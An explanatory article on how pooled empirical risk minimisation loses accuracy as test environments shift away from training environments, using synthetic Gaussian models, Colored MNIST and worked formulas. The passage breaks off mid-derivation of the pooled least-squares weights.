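# How pooled empirical risk minimisation loses accuracy as test environments move away from training environments: evidence from synthetic Gaussian data

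## What does it mean for a test environment to move away from the training environments?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a classifier. It chooses, from a set of candidate rules, the one with the lowest average error on labelled examples. These examples often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or years, and practitioners usually merge them into one training set. The resulting classifier tends to do well on new examples from the same sources, but it can do much worse on examples from a different source. How much worse depends on the size and direction of the difference. Researchers study this dependence partly with artificial data from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, because they can set the difference to any value and calculate the loss of accuracy exactly.

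The field's stock example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed this failure in a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". As *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, detecting grass is a successful strategy as long as the cows in the data stand on grass.

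Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that cows appear on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. If camels appear on sand at the same rates, and the merged data contain equal numbers of both animals and equal numbers of pictures from both countries, a rule that uses only the background is right on 85% of the merged data. In any country, this rule's accuracy equals q, the share of pictures in which the animal has its usual background. Its accuracy would therefore be 50%, the same as chance, in a third country with q = 50%, and 10% in one with q = 10%. A rule that used the animal's shape and was right 75% of the time everywhere would be less accurate than the background rule on the training data, but more accurate wherever q is below 75%.

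The test country moves away from the training countries as q falls below 80%, and the gap is how far below 80% it is. A classifier's accuracy curve plots its test accuracy against the gap, with the classifier kept fixed after training. When q is below 50%, the background points to the wrong animal more often than to the right one, and this is called a reversal.

### Environments, risk and pooled ERM

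An environment is one probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y, such as the pictures from one country, the patients of one hospital or one setting of a simulator. Many authors use the word "domain" instead. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, describe environments as versions of the data collection process that differ in time, location, experimental intervention or other circumstances. The risk of a classifier f in environment e, with distribution P_e, is its expected loss there:

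$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. If it equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Training normally uses a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, because the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose training environment e supplies n_e examples, and n is the total. Pooled ERM merges them all and picks the classifier that minimises

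$$\hat R_{\text{pool}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\big) = \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(f),$$

where $\hat R_e(f)$ is the average loss on the examples from e alone. The right-hand form is a weighted average of the environments' losses, and the weights reflect nothing more than how much data each environment happened to supply. The origin of an individual example makes no difference to the result.

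Information about which environment each example came from is often lost before training begins. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the NIST handwriting data, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the MNIST version shuffled the data so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but removed the evidence about which patterns hold across writers. Clinical datasets often never had reliable records of where each example came from, which is why *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that the learner has only pooled data.

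### What the usual guarantee covers

The theory behind ERM rests on a few assumptions, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out. The training examples are independent draws from one distribution P. Nobody needs to know P, and it may have any shape, but it must stay fixed. For a finite set F of candidate classifiers, Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the standard bound on the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

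$$R(f) - \hat R(f) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\Big(\log |F| + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.03, so the true error rate exceeds the training error by at most about three percentage points.

For pooled ERM, P is the mixture of the training environments, so the bound applies to fresh examples from that mixture and does not guarantee low error in each training environment. A classifier with 3% error on the mixture could have 60% error in an environment that supplies 5% of the data, if it makes no mistakes elsewhere. Pooled ERM can therefore do badly even when the test environment only re-weights the training environments, and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) also finds ERM insufficient in that case.

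The bound does not apply outside the mixture. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which, as Kouw and Loog explain, limits how far a sample average strays from its own expected value. The inequality does not limit how far that average is from the expected value under another distribution. More data from the same environments will shrink the right-hand side of the bound towards zero but will not determine accuracy in a new environment.

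Any guarantee for a new environment needs an assumption that relates it to the training environments. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) gives a simple example: if every hospital in the training data serves an identical population, and a rural population differs markedly from it, there is little reason to expect what was learned from the hospitals to apply to the rural population. One common assumption is that the environments are themselves random draws from a distribution over environments. Training environments then act like training examples, and the learner has to generalise at two levels, across examples and across environments (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*). This kind of guarantee applies to the average over environments, so it gives little assurance about a single environment that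 an experimenter has deliberately placed far from the training environments.

### Invariant and environment-dependent features

A feature is invariant if the probability of each label, given the feature, is the same in every environment e. Otherwise, the feature is environment-dependent, or "spurious" in much of the literature. In the cows and camels example, shape is supposed to be invariant and background environment-dependent.

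Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical example with a real-valued label Y. In each environment, X₁ is Gaussian with variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares prediction of Y from X₁ alone has coefficient 1 for every σ², while a prediction from X₂ alone has coefficient σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² = 10 and 0.976 when σ² = 20. When least squares is fitted to both features on equal amounts of pooled data from those two environments, it puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂ and 1/16 on X₁. The pooled rule's mean squared error is below 1 in both training environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses X₁ alone. But in a test environment with σ² = 0.1, the pooled rule has an error of 0.88 and the X₁ rule has an error of 0.1.

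The definition varies slightly between papers. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average label, given the feature, stay the same across environments, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) requires that the whole distribution of labels, given the feature, stay the same. X₁ meets only the weaker requirement, because the spread of Y around it changes with σ². With two classes the definitions are equivalent, because the average of a 0/1 label is the probability of class 1.

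Invariance also depends on which environments are considered. If cows had stood on grass 80% of the time in both countries, and camels on sand at the same rate, the link between background and animal would have looked invariant in the training data.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor changes. The examples in the table come from Kouw and Loog.

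| What changes | What stays fixed | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X) | P(Y given X) | Covariate shift | A street survey reaches too many people who live in the city centre |
| The label given the inputs, P(Y given X) | P(X) | Concept shift | Doctors start to count more outcomes as "complications" |
| The class frequencies, P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Prior shift or label shift | A new maintenance policy makes machine faults rarer |

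The rows overlap, because a change in class frequencies usually also changes the probability of each label given the inputs. For example, if a cow and a camel are equally likely to produce a particular blurred silhouette, that silhouette is a cow with probability 0.3 where 30% of the animals are cows, and 0.7 where 70% are.

What changes when the backgrounds are swapped depends on what X contains. If X is only the background, the inputs stay half grass and half sand, and only the distribution of the label given the input changes. If X is the whole picture and the shape determines the label, only the distribution of pictures changes. If some shapes are ambiguous, both change. An ambiguous shape on grass is a cow with odds of 85 to 15 in the pooled data, but 15 to 85 in a country with q = 15%. Both also change with Gaussian features when the classes overlap.

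Such data is often easier to describe in terms of correlation shift and diversity shift. Correlation shift is a change in how features already seen in training relate to the label, as when cows and camels swap backgrounds. Diversity shift is the appearance at test time of feature values that training did not cover, such as a snowy background. Under diversity shift, it may be meaningless to ask whether the distribution of labels given inputs has changed. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the standard measure of concept shift is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap, because the training distribution does not determine label probabilities for inputs it never produces.

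The choice of distance also matters, because a distance computed from inputs alone can be zero even when a rule loses all its accuracy. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews a classic upper bound on the test error, which is the sum of three terms: the training error, a divergence between the two input distributions, and the combined error of the single best classifier for both environments. Estimating the combined error requires test labels. For background-only rules, the inputs are identical when q goes from 100% to 0%, so the divergence is zero even though the background rule loses all its accuracy. The bound still holds because the error rates of any background-only rule in the two environments add up to 100%, which makes the combined error 100%.

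### With and without data from the test environment

In domain generalisation, the learner sees no inputs or labels from the test environment during training. In domain adaptation, it has some test data, usually unlabelled inputs and sometimes a few labels. A hospital with unlabelled scans from a new MRI scanner can use domain adaptation, but a company selling a diagnostic program to hospitals whose data it has never seen needs domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) consider domain generalisation the better approximation to real prediction tasks. They also warn that researchers can let test data in unnoticed by using them to choose a model's settings.

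How much test data helps depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, unlabelled test inputs are enough in principle, because the learner can weight each training example by how much more common its input is at test time than in training. When class frequencies change, the learner needs only the new frequencies. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled test data. However, Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a labelled test sample reduces the amount of training data needed by at most a constant factor unless the sample is large enough to learn from on its own.

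An accuracy curve for pooled ERM measures domain generalisation. Training uses no data from the test environment, and every point on the curve shows the accuracy of the same classifier.

### Why experimenters build their own environments

Researchers can seldom vary the gap between training and test environments in real data while holding everything else fixed. Beery and colleagues tried harder than most. They used twenty automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, which kept the region and its species roughly constant, and tested a classifier both at the locations it was trained on and at new ones. Its error rate was 19.06% at the old locations and 41.04% at the new ones. But the locations differ in background, lighting, type of camera and local mix of species. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%,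 but the relative increase between old and new locations rose from 115% to 140%. Background is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though the data can't show how much each difference contributes. There is also no natural measure of how far one camera site's environment is from another's.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* that the test environments in most benchmarks represent different directions of shift at a largely fixed degree. Measuring accuracy once under training conditions and once at a distance from them cannot show whether it declines steadily or stays level and then drops sharply. Data from strongly shifted conditions are also rare, so accuracy under large shifts usually isn't measured.

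Synthetic environments remove these obstacles but are less realistic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in artificial datasets the experimenter knows in advance which features will carry over. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) reduces the cows and camels to lists of Gaussian numbers, some standing for the animal and the rest for the background. In each environment, one parameter sets how often the background matches the animal (0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in the three training environments) and another sets the share of cows (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). An experimenter can change either parameter without changing the other.

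The calculations use Gaussian variables, each defined by its mean μ, which is its centre, and its variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance, σ, is the standard deviation. The normal cumulative function Φ(z) gives the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. It rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, with Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). For a Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a value below t is Φ((t − μ)/σ).

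Suppose a background score is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever the score is above zero has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. If the means shift to +0.5 and −0.5 in a test environment, the same classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Its accuracy is 50% when the means are both zero, and 16% when the mean is −1 for cows and +1 for camels.

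## How is a family of synthetic Gaussian environments built?

A family of synthetic environments is a procedure for drawing labelled examples. Some of its parameters are the same in every environment and determine the invariant features. The experimenter chooses the other parameters separately for each environment. Three Gaussian families are in common use: a classification model, a regression chain and a set of small test problems. A dataset of coloured digits applies the same idea to images.

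### A label and two groups of features

The classification model comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They draw a label y, then draw features whose means depend on the label, and finally combine the features into the input x that the classifier sees:

$$y=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{with probability } \eta\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

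$$z_c\sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e)$$

The vector z_c holds the invariant features and z_e the environment-dependent ones. The identity matrix I means that the features within a group have equal variances and are independent of each other once the label is known.

| Parameter | What it controls | Same in every environment? |
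|---|---|---|
| η | Share of examples in class +1 | Yes |
| μ_c, σ_c | How well the invariant features separate the classes | Yes |
| μ_e | Strength and direction of the link between environment-dependent features and label | No |
| σ_e | Noise in the environment-dependent features | No |
| f | How the features combine into the input | Yes |

The background score described earlier is a single environment-dependent feature with σ_e = 1. Its mean μ_e was 1 in training and 0.5, 0 or −1 at test time.

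The mixing function f must be injective, so different feature values always produce different inputs. It can leave the features as they are, rotate them or transform them nonlinearly. If f is linear, a linear classifier on x can express any rule that a linear classifier on z_c and z_e can. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the class means exact opposites only to simplify the calculations, and note that their proofs do not need this.

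The model gives the invariant-only classifier as a formula. Given the invariant features alone, the log-odds of class +1 are

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid z_c)}{P(y=-1\mid z_c)}=\frac{2\,\mu_c^{\top}z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

and the classifier answers +1 when this is positive. Nothing in the formula depends on the environment. With balanced classes (η = ½), its accuracy is Φ(‖μ_c‖/σ_c) everywhere, where ‖μ_c‖ is the length of the vector μ_c. A classifier that knows the environment's own μ_e and σ_e can add the term 2μ_e·z_e/σ_e² to the log-odds. This gives the in-environment optimum, with accuracy

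$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\|\mu_c\|^2}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{\|\mu_e\|^2}{\sigma_e^2}}\right).$$

If both ratios equal 1, the invariant-only classifier is right 84% of the time and the in-environment optimum is 92%.

In this model, the environment-dependent features can become less informative only if their two clusters move closer together or become noisier. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses a variant in which each group of features has a hidden two-valued attribute, such as grass or sand, that agrees with the label with probability ζ. The features are Gaussian around a mean set by the attribute, not by the label. The agreement rate ζ controls how often the background matches the animal, and the squared Mahalanobis distance μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, controls how easy the background is to recognise. The two can be varied separately,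 so a cow can appear against a background that is clearly sand.

### The regression chain

Arjovsky and colleagues' example with a real-valued label is a chain of three assignments, carried out in order:

$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The environment sets σ². Within one environment, least squares on both features gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), so the fitted rule depends more on X₂ when the step from X₁ to Y is noisier.

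The parameter σ² affects the spread of X₁, the noise in Y and, through Y, the spread of X₂. It also affects how well anyone can predict Y. The rule that uses only X₁ has a mean squared error of σ², so its error doubles between the two training environments, where σ² is 10 and 20, even though the rule remains correct. An increase in error between environments therefore does not by itself show that a rule has failed to carry over.

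The chain is one member of a much larger family. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an environment to replace the equation for X₁ or X₂ with any other, such as X₂ ← 10⁶, and to vary the noise in Y within a finite range. Any rule with a non-zero weight on X₂, however small, has unbounded worst-case error over these environments. A curve of error over moderate gaps can show the difference between a rule that depends slightly on X₂ and one that depends on it almost completely, but worst-case error cannot.

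The experiments use ten-dimensional X₁ and X₂ and replace the fixed coefficients with random Gaussian ones. Some versions add a hidden variable that influences X₁, X₂ and Y, and some give the learner a rotated version of the features. Each environment has a number e, which is 0.2, 2 or 5 in training. This number sets the standard deviation of the noise in Y in half the versions and in X₂ in the other half.

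Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, use a chain from X₁ to Y to X₂ in which only the link from Y to X₂ changes at test time. X₁ is Gaussian with variance 1, Y is 2X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is ½Y plus noise. Because the change doesn't affect X₁ or Y, predicting Y as 2X₁ gives the same error, about 4.01, in every environment. They use noise with two peaks because their training method cannot separate this causal rule from the least-squares rule when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. A purely Gaussian family can therefore put some methods at a disadvantage, although it suits the study of pooled ERM.

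### Three linear unit tests

Aubin and colleagues built three small problems, each difficult for a different reason. By default, each problem has five invariant and five environment-dependent features, three training environments and 10,000 examples per environment.

Their regression problem is a vector version of the chain. The matrices W₁ and W₂ have random Gaussian entries, and the label is the average of five intermediate values:

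$$x_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_e^2 I),\quad \tilde y\sim\mathcal N(W_1x_{\text{inv}},\sigma_e^2 I),\quad x_{\text{dep}}\sim\mathcal N(W_2\tilde y, I),\quad y=\tfrac15\textstyle\sum_j\tilde y_j$$

The cows and camels problem draws one of four combinations. If s is the share of cows and p the probability that the background matches the animal, the probabilities are ps for a cow on grass, (1 − p)s for a cow on sand, p(1 − s) for a camel on sand and (1 − p)(1 − s) for a camel on grass. The features are then

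$$x_{\text{inv}}=0.01\,(a\mathbf 1+\varepsilon),\qquad x_{\text{dep}}=b\mathbf 1+\varepsilon',\qquad y=1 \text{ if } \textstyle\sum_j x_{\text{inv},j}>0, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where **1** is a vector of ones, a is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and ε and ε′ are Gaussian noise. The animal features determine the label exactly, but they are a hundred times smaller than the background features. A classifier needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent and most forms of regularisation make such weights hard to reach.

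The third problem is the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues with a weak invariant signal. Labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$x_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(\pm 0.1\cdot\mathbf 1,\ 0.1\,I),\qquad x_{\text{dep}}\sim\mathcal N(\pm\mu_e,\ 0.1\,I),\qquad \mu_e\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

with plus for label 0 and minus for label 1. Each environment draws its own μ_e. The typical length of μ_e is about 2.2, ten times the length of the invariant mean, so the environment-dependent features separate the classes far better within any one environment.

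| Problem | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1.5 | σ² = 2 |
| Cows and camels | p = 0.95, s = 0.3 | p = 0.97, s = 0.5 | p = 0.99, s = 0.7 |
| Small invariant margin | random μ_e | random μ_e | random μ_e |

Each problem also has a "scrambled" version, in which the same random rotation mixes all ten features in every environment. A linear rule can undo the rotation, so the best achievable accuracy does not change. But a method that selects individual inputs can no longer keep the invariant ones and drop the rest.

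The noise level is worth checking when rebuilding the small-margin problem. Aubin and colleagues write 0.1 as a variance, which would limit the invariant-only classifier to an accuracy of Φ(0.71), or 76%. But they describe that classifier's error as small and report an error of 0.00 for their reference classifier. A standard deviation of 0.1 fits this better because it raises the limit to 98.7%.

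For testing, Aubin and colleagues draw new data from the same environments and shuffle the environment-dependent features at random across examples, so that each animal receives the background of some other animal. This shows whether a classifier uses the background, but it tests only one size of gap between training and test environments, so it gives no accuracy curve. It also never reverses the correlation between background and animal.

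Shuffling also differs from setting μ_e to zero, because shuffled features are as large as before and still push the classifier strongly towards one class, now a random one. Suppose the invariant features move a classifier's score one standard deviation towards the right class and the environment-dependent features move it two. The accuracy is then Φ(1), or 84%, with μ_e = 0, but the average of Φ(3) and Φ(−1), or 58%, with shuffled features.

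### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image dataset with the same structure from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flip it with probability 0.25 to get the final label y. They then flip y with probability p_e to get a colour code z, and colour the digit red if z = 1 and green if z = 0. The flip probability p_e is the only thing that differs between environments:

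| Environment | p_e | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Training 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Test | 0.9 | 10% |

The shape of the digit is the invariant feature. Because of the flipped labels, even perfect digit recognition gives only 75% accuracy, so colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments.

The standard test environment is again a single point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* instead plots results over a range of colour probabilities, and uses the fact that risk is linear in the probabilities of the examples. An environment with flip probability p is a mixture of one where colour always agrees with the label and one where it never does, in proportions 1 − p and p. If A(p) is the accuracy of a fixed classifier, then

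$$A(p)=(1-p)\,A(0)+p\,A(1).$$

The accuracy of any fixed classifier on Colored MNIST is therefore linear in p. Accuracy is also linear in the agreement rate ζ in the Gaussian variant, and in p in the cows and camels problem, as long as the share of cows stays fixed. To test whether accuracy can fall slowly at first and then quickly, an experimenter has to move the features themselves.

### Ways to widen the gap

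The table lists several ways to move a test environment away from the training environments in the classification model. Here μ_e and σ_e are the training values, and R_θ is a rotation by the angle θ. The last column describes a classifier trained in the test environment itself, and assumes balanced classes.

| Change | Environment-dependent features at test time | Measure of the gap | In-environment optimum |
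|---|---|---|---|
| Scale or reverse the mean | N(y·aμ_e, σ_e²I) | a, from 1 through 0 to −1 | Falls to the invariant-only accuracy at a = 0, then rises again |
| Rotate the mean | N(y·R_θμ_e, σ_e²I) | θ, from 0° to 180° | Constant |
| Offset both classes together | N(yμ_e + δ, σ_e²I) | Length of δ in standard deviations | Constant |
| Inflate the variance | N(yμ_e, kσ_e²I) | k, from 1 upwards | Falls towards the invariant-only accuracy |
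| Change the agreement rate | Mean +μ_e or −μ_e, matching the label with probability ζ | ζ, from its training value to 0 | Lowest at ζ = ½ |

With balanced classes, a reversal is pure correlation shift, because the environment-dependent features have the same marginal distribution at a = 1 and a = −1. A large offset or a large variance causes diversity shift. If a linear classifier's threshold lies midway between two balanced classes and its score is higher on average for the positive class in training, an offset or extra noise can lower its accuracy to 50% but not below. A reversal can lower it to nearly zero if the classifier relies mainly on the environment-dependent features.

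Scaling and rotating the class means can produce the same accuracy for different reasons. *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (Sun, Zhang and Watkins, 2026) considers two environments with balanced classes, means ±μ and variance 1, where θ is the angle between the environments' mean vectors. A rule that is optimal in one environment has an error rate of Φ(−‖μ‖ cos θ) in the other, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean in the test environment. The best possible error rate there is Φ(−‖μ‖). With ‖μ‖ = 2 and a rotation of 60°, the transferred rule is wrong 16% of the time, while the best rule for the new environment is wrong only 2% of the time. If the mean instead shrinks to half its length, the transferred rule is also wrong 16% of the time, but no rule could do better because the classes overlap more.

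No single distance covers all these changes. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far apart environments are by a number γ, based on the largest difference between environments in the mean of any one environment-dependent feature. They note that environments with a large γ can still be almost the same in some directions, so they add a condition on directions. For example, suppose the class means of two features are ±(1, 0) in training, so that a classifier uses only the first feature. Moving the class means to ±(1, 2) doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, but moving them to ±(−1, 0) reverses the feature it relies on. The largest change in any coordinate is 2 in both cases. If the horizontal axis of a curve shows the gap between environments, the direction of the gap therefore needs to be stated as well as its size.

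### An experiment that yields a curve

The following pseudocode scales the environment-dependent mean from its average training value, μ̄, to a full reversal:

```
set η = 1/2, μ_c, σ_c, σ_e and the training means μ_1, ..., μ_E
μ̄ = average of the training means
for each random seed:
    draw n labelled examples from each training environment
    f = classifier with the lowest average loss on the merged examples
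    g = classifier trained the same way on the invariant features only
    for a in 1.0, 0.9, ..., -1.0:
        draw a large new test set with environment-dependent mean a·μ̄
        record the accuracy of f and of g
for each a:
    compute the in-environment optimum from its formula
plot f, g and the optimum against 1 − a, with the spread over seeds
```

The experimenter keeps f fixed as a varies so that the curve shows how well a rule carries over. If f were retrained at each value of a, the curve would show how hard each environment is. In the example with both ratios equal to 1, a retrained classifier would be 92% accurate both before and after a full reversal, because a reversed feature is as informative as the original.

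Of the two reference curves, the in-environment optimum shows how much of a fall in accuracy was unavoidable, and the invariant-only classifier shows whether the environment-dependent features are still helping. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues' pooled ERM network classified 17.1% of test images correctly, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale versions of the images. The in-environment optimum was 90%, since answering the opposite of what the colour suggests is right nine times out of ten. A classifier trained in the test environment could therefore do as well as one trained in the easier of the two training environments, so the failure was entirely due to the learned rule. The squared errors of Yang and colleagues show the same pattern. When the sign of the link from Y to X₂ flips, the error of pooled least squares rises from 2.86 to 9.17, compared with about 4.01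 for the causal rule. A linear rule fitted after the flip would again have an error of about 2.86, because the new X₂ is a mirror image of the old one.

It is useful to train the invariant-only classifier as well as calculate its accuracy. On Colored MNIST the calculated limit is 75%, but the greyscale network reaches only 73.0% because it learns digit shapes from limited data. Pooled ERM has a similar loss, so the trained classifier is the fairer comparison. Aubin and colleagues randomise the environment-dependent features in the training data as well as the test data, then run ERM to get their reference classifier. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a network that is given only the colour, and versions of the dataset in which colour is the invariant feature and the digit is not. These versions distinguish a method that detects invariance from one that merely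 prefers shapes to colours.

Only one parameter should change along a curve, because two changes can partly cancel. In one test environment, Yang and colleagues triple the noise in X₂ and also double the coefficient that links X₂ to Y. Their equations imply that tripling the noise alone would raise the error of pooled least squares to about 9.6, and that doubling the coefficient as well brings it down to about 8.7 (their simulation gave 8.93), so the combined result understates the effect of the noise. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, deliberately change both a feature's agreement with the label and the feature noise. In their hardest setting, the feature agrees with the label in 99.9% and 90% of training cases but only 20% and 0.1% of test cases, while the variance of the noise rises from 0.1 and 0.2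 to 2.0 and 2.5. This is a reasonable test of a method meant for mixed shifts, but it cannot show how much each change reduces accuracy.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, come close to the ideal design, although for regression. In their model, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, where all the causes and noise terms are standard Gaussian and the learner sees C₂ and X but not C₁. They perturb one variable at a time, with a strength δ between 0 and 4, and compare pooled least squares on C₂ alone with pooled least squares on C₂ and X over 1,000 repetitions. They also derive where the curves should cross. If β is the pooled weight on X, and the mean of C₁ is the same as in training, the rule without X is better when

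$$\mathrm{Var}(X)-\mathrm{Var}(C_2)>\frac{2}{\beta}.$$

For a rule trained on unperturbed data, β is ½ and the threshold is 4. The left-hand side starts at 2 and grows by δ² when noise of standard deviation δ is added to X, so the curves cross at δ = √2. Adding noise to C₂ raises both variances equally and never makes the curves cross. A simulation that agrees with a derived condition like this one is much less likely to contain programming errors.

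The invariant-only reference also has a limit in their model. Because C₁ is hidden, a shift in its mean changes the average of Y for a given C₂, so even the rule that uses only C₂, a true cause of Y, is no longer invariant. The classification model does not have this problem because the learner can in principle recover all of z_c.

Repeating the experiment with different random seeds separates the effect of the gap from chance variation in the training data, a network's starting weights and any randomly chosen environments. Aubin and colleagues repeat their whole procedure 50 times, including the data sampling. The test sets should also be large, because sampling error could hide the start of a decline. An accuracy of 84% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.12 percentage points with 100,000.

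Poor accuracy caused by too little training data can also be mistaken for a failure to generalise to new environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues rule this out by assuming infinitely many examples from each environment. In a simulation, the experimenter can enlarge the training set and see whether the loss of accuracy shrinks. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for a feature whose sign reverses between environments. At every sample size, ERM's squared error after the reversal was about 18 times its training error, while the ratio for a causal predictor stayed near 1.

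The curve should start from accuracy on fresh examples at zero gap, not from accuracy on the training examples. Arjovsky and colleagues report 87.4% for pooled ERM in the training environments of Colored MNIST. No classifier can exceed about 85% on fresh data from that mixture, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and digit shape is a weaker guide. The excess suggests the network had memorised some of the flipped labels. If the curve started at 87.4%, the loss of this excess on fresh data would be mistaken for an effect of the shift.

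Class frequencies also need to stay fixed, since changing η moves the best threshold even when every feature's distribution within each class stays the same. Settings such as the learning rate or penalty strength should be chosen without test data. Aubin and colleagues select them on held-out data from the training environments. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues instead give each method the setting that minimises its worst test error, which they say is not usable in practice. This shows what a method could achieve with ideal tuning, which may be much better than what it achieves when the test environment is unknown.

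## How much accuracy does pooled ERM lose as the gap grows?

In the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the accuracy of any linear classifier has an exact formula. So does the classifier that pooled training produces, if it minimises squared loss and has unlimited data. Together the two formulas give the whole accuracy curve without a simulation. The simplest case has balanced classes, one invariant feature, one environment-dependent feature and noise of variance 1 in both:

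$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y,\,1),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,m,\,1),\qquad y=\pm1$$

The invariant feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, in every environment. The environment-dependent feature has mean m in class +1, and m differs between environments. If m was positive in training, a negative m in a test environment is a reversal.

### The accuracy of a linear rule

A linear rule computes the score w_c z_c + w_e z_e and answers +1 if the score is positive. In class +1, the score is Gaussian with mean w_c + w_e m and variance w_c² + w_e², because the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the other. Class −1 is the mirror image. The rule's accuracy is therefore

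$$A(m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c+w_e\,m}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_e^2}}\right).$$

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a feature that agrees with the label in one group of examples and opposes it in another. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only their ratio matters.

The accuracy also equals Φ(√(1 + m²) cos θ), where θ is the angle between the weights (w_c, w_e) and the mean vector (1, m), as in the earlier comparison of scaled and rotated means. At θ = 0, accuracy reaches the in-environment optimum, Φ(√(1 + m²)).

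### The weights that pooled training chooses

Least squares treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers and minimises the average of (y − w_c z_c − w_e z_e)². Let m̄ be the mean of m over the training environments and v its variance, with each environment weighted by its share of the data. On the pooled data, the average of z_c² is 2, the average of z_e² is 1 + v + m̄², and the average of z_c z_e is m̄. The averages of y z_c and y z_e are 1 and m̄. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations:

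$$2w_c+\bar m\,w_e=1,\qquad \bar m\,w_c+(1+v+\bar m^2)\,w_e=\bar m$$

Their solution is

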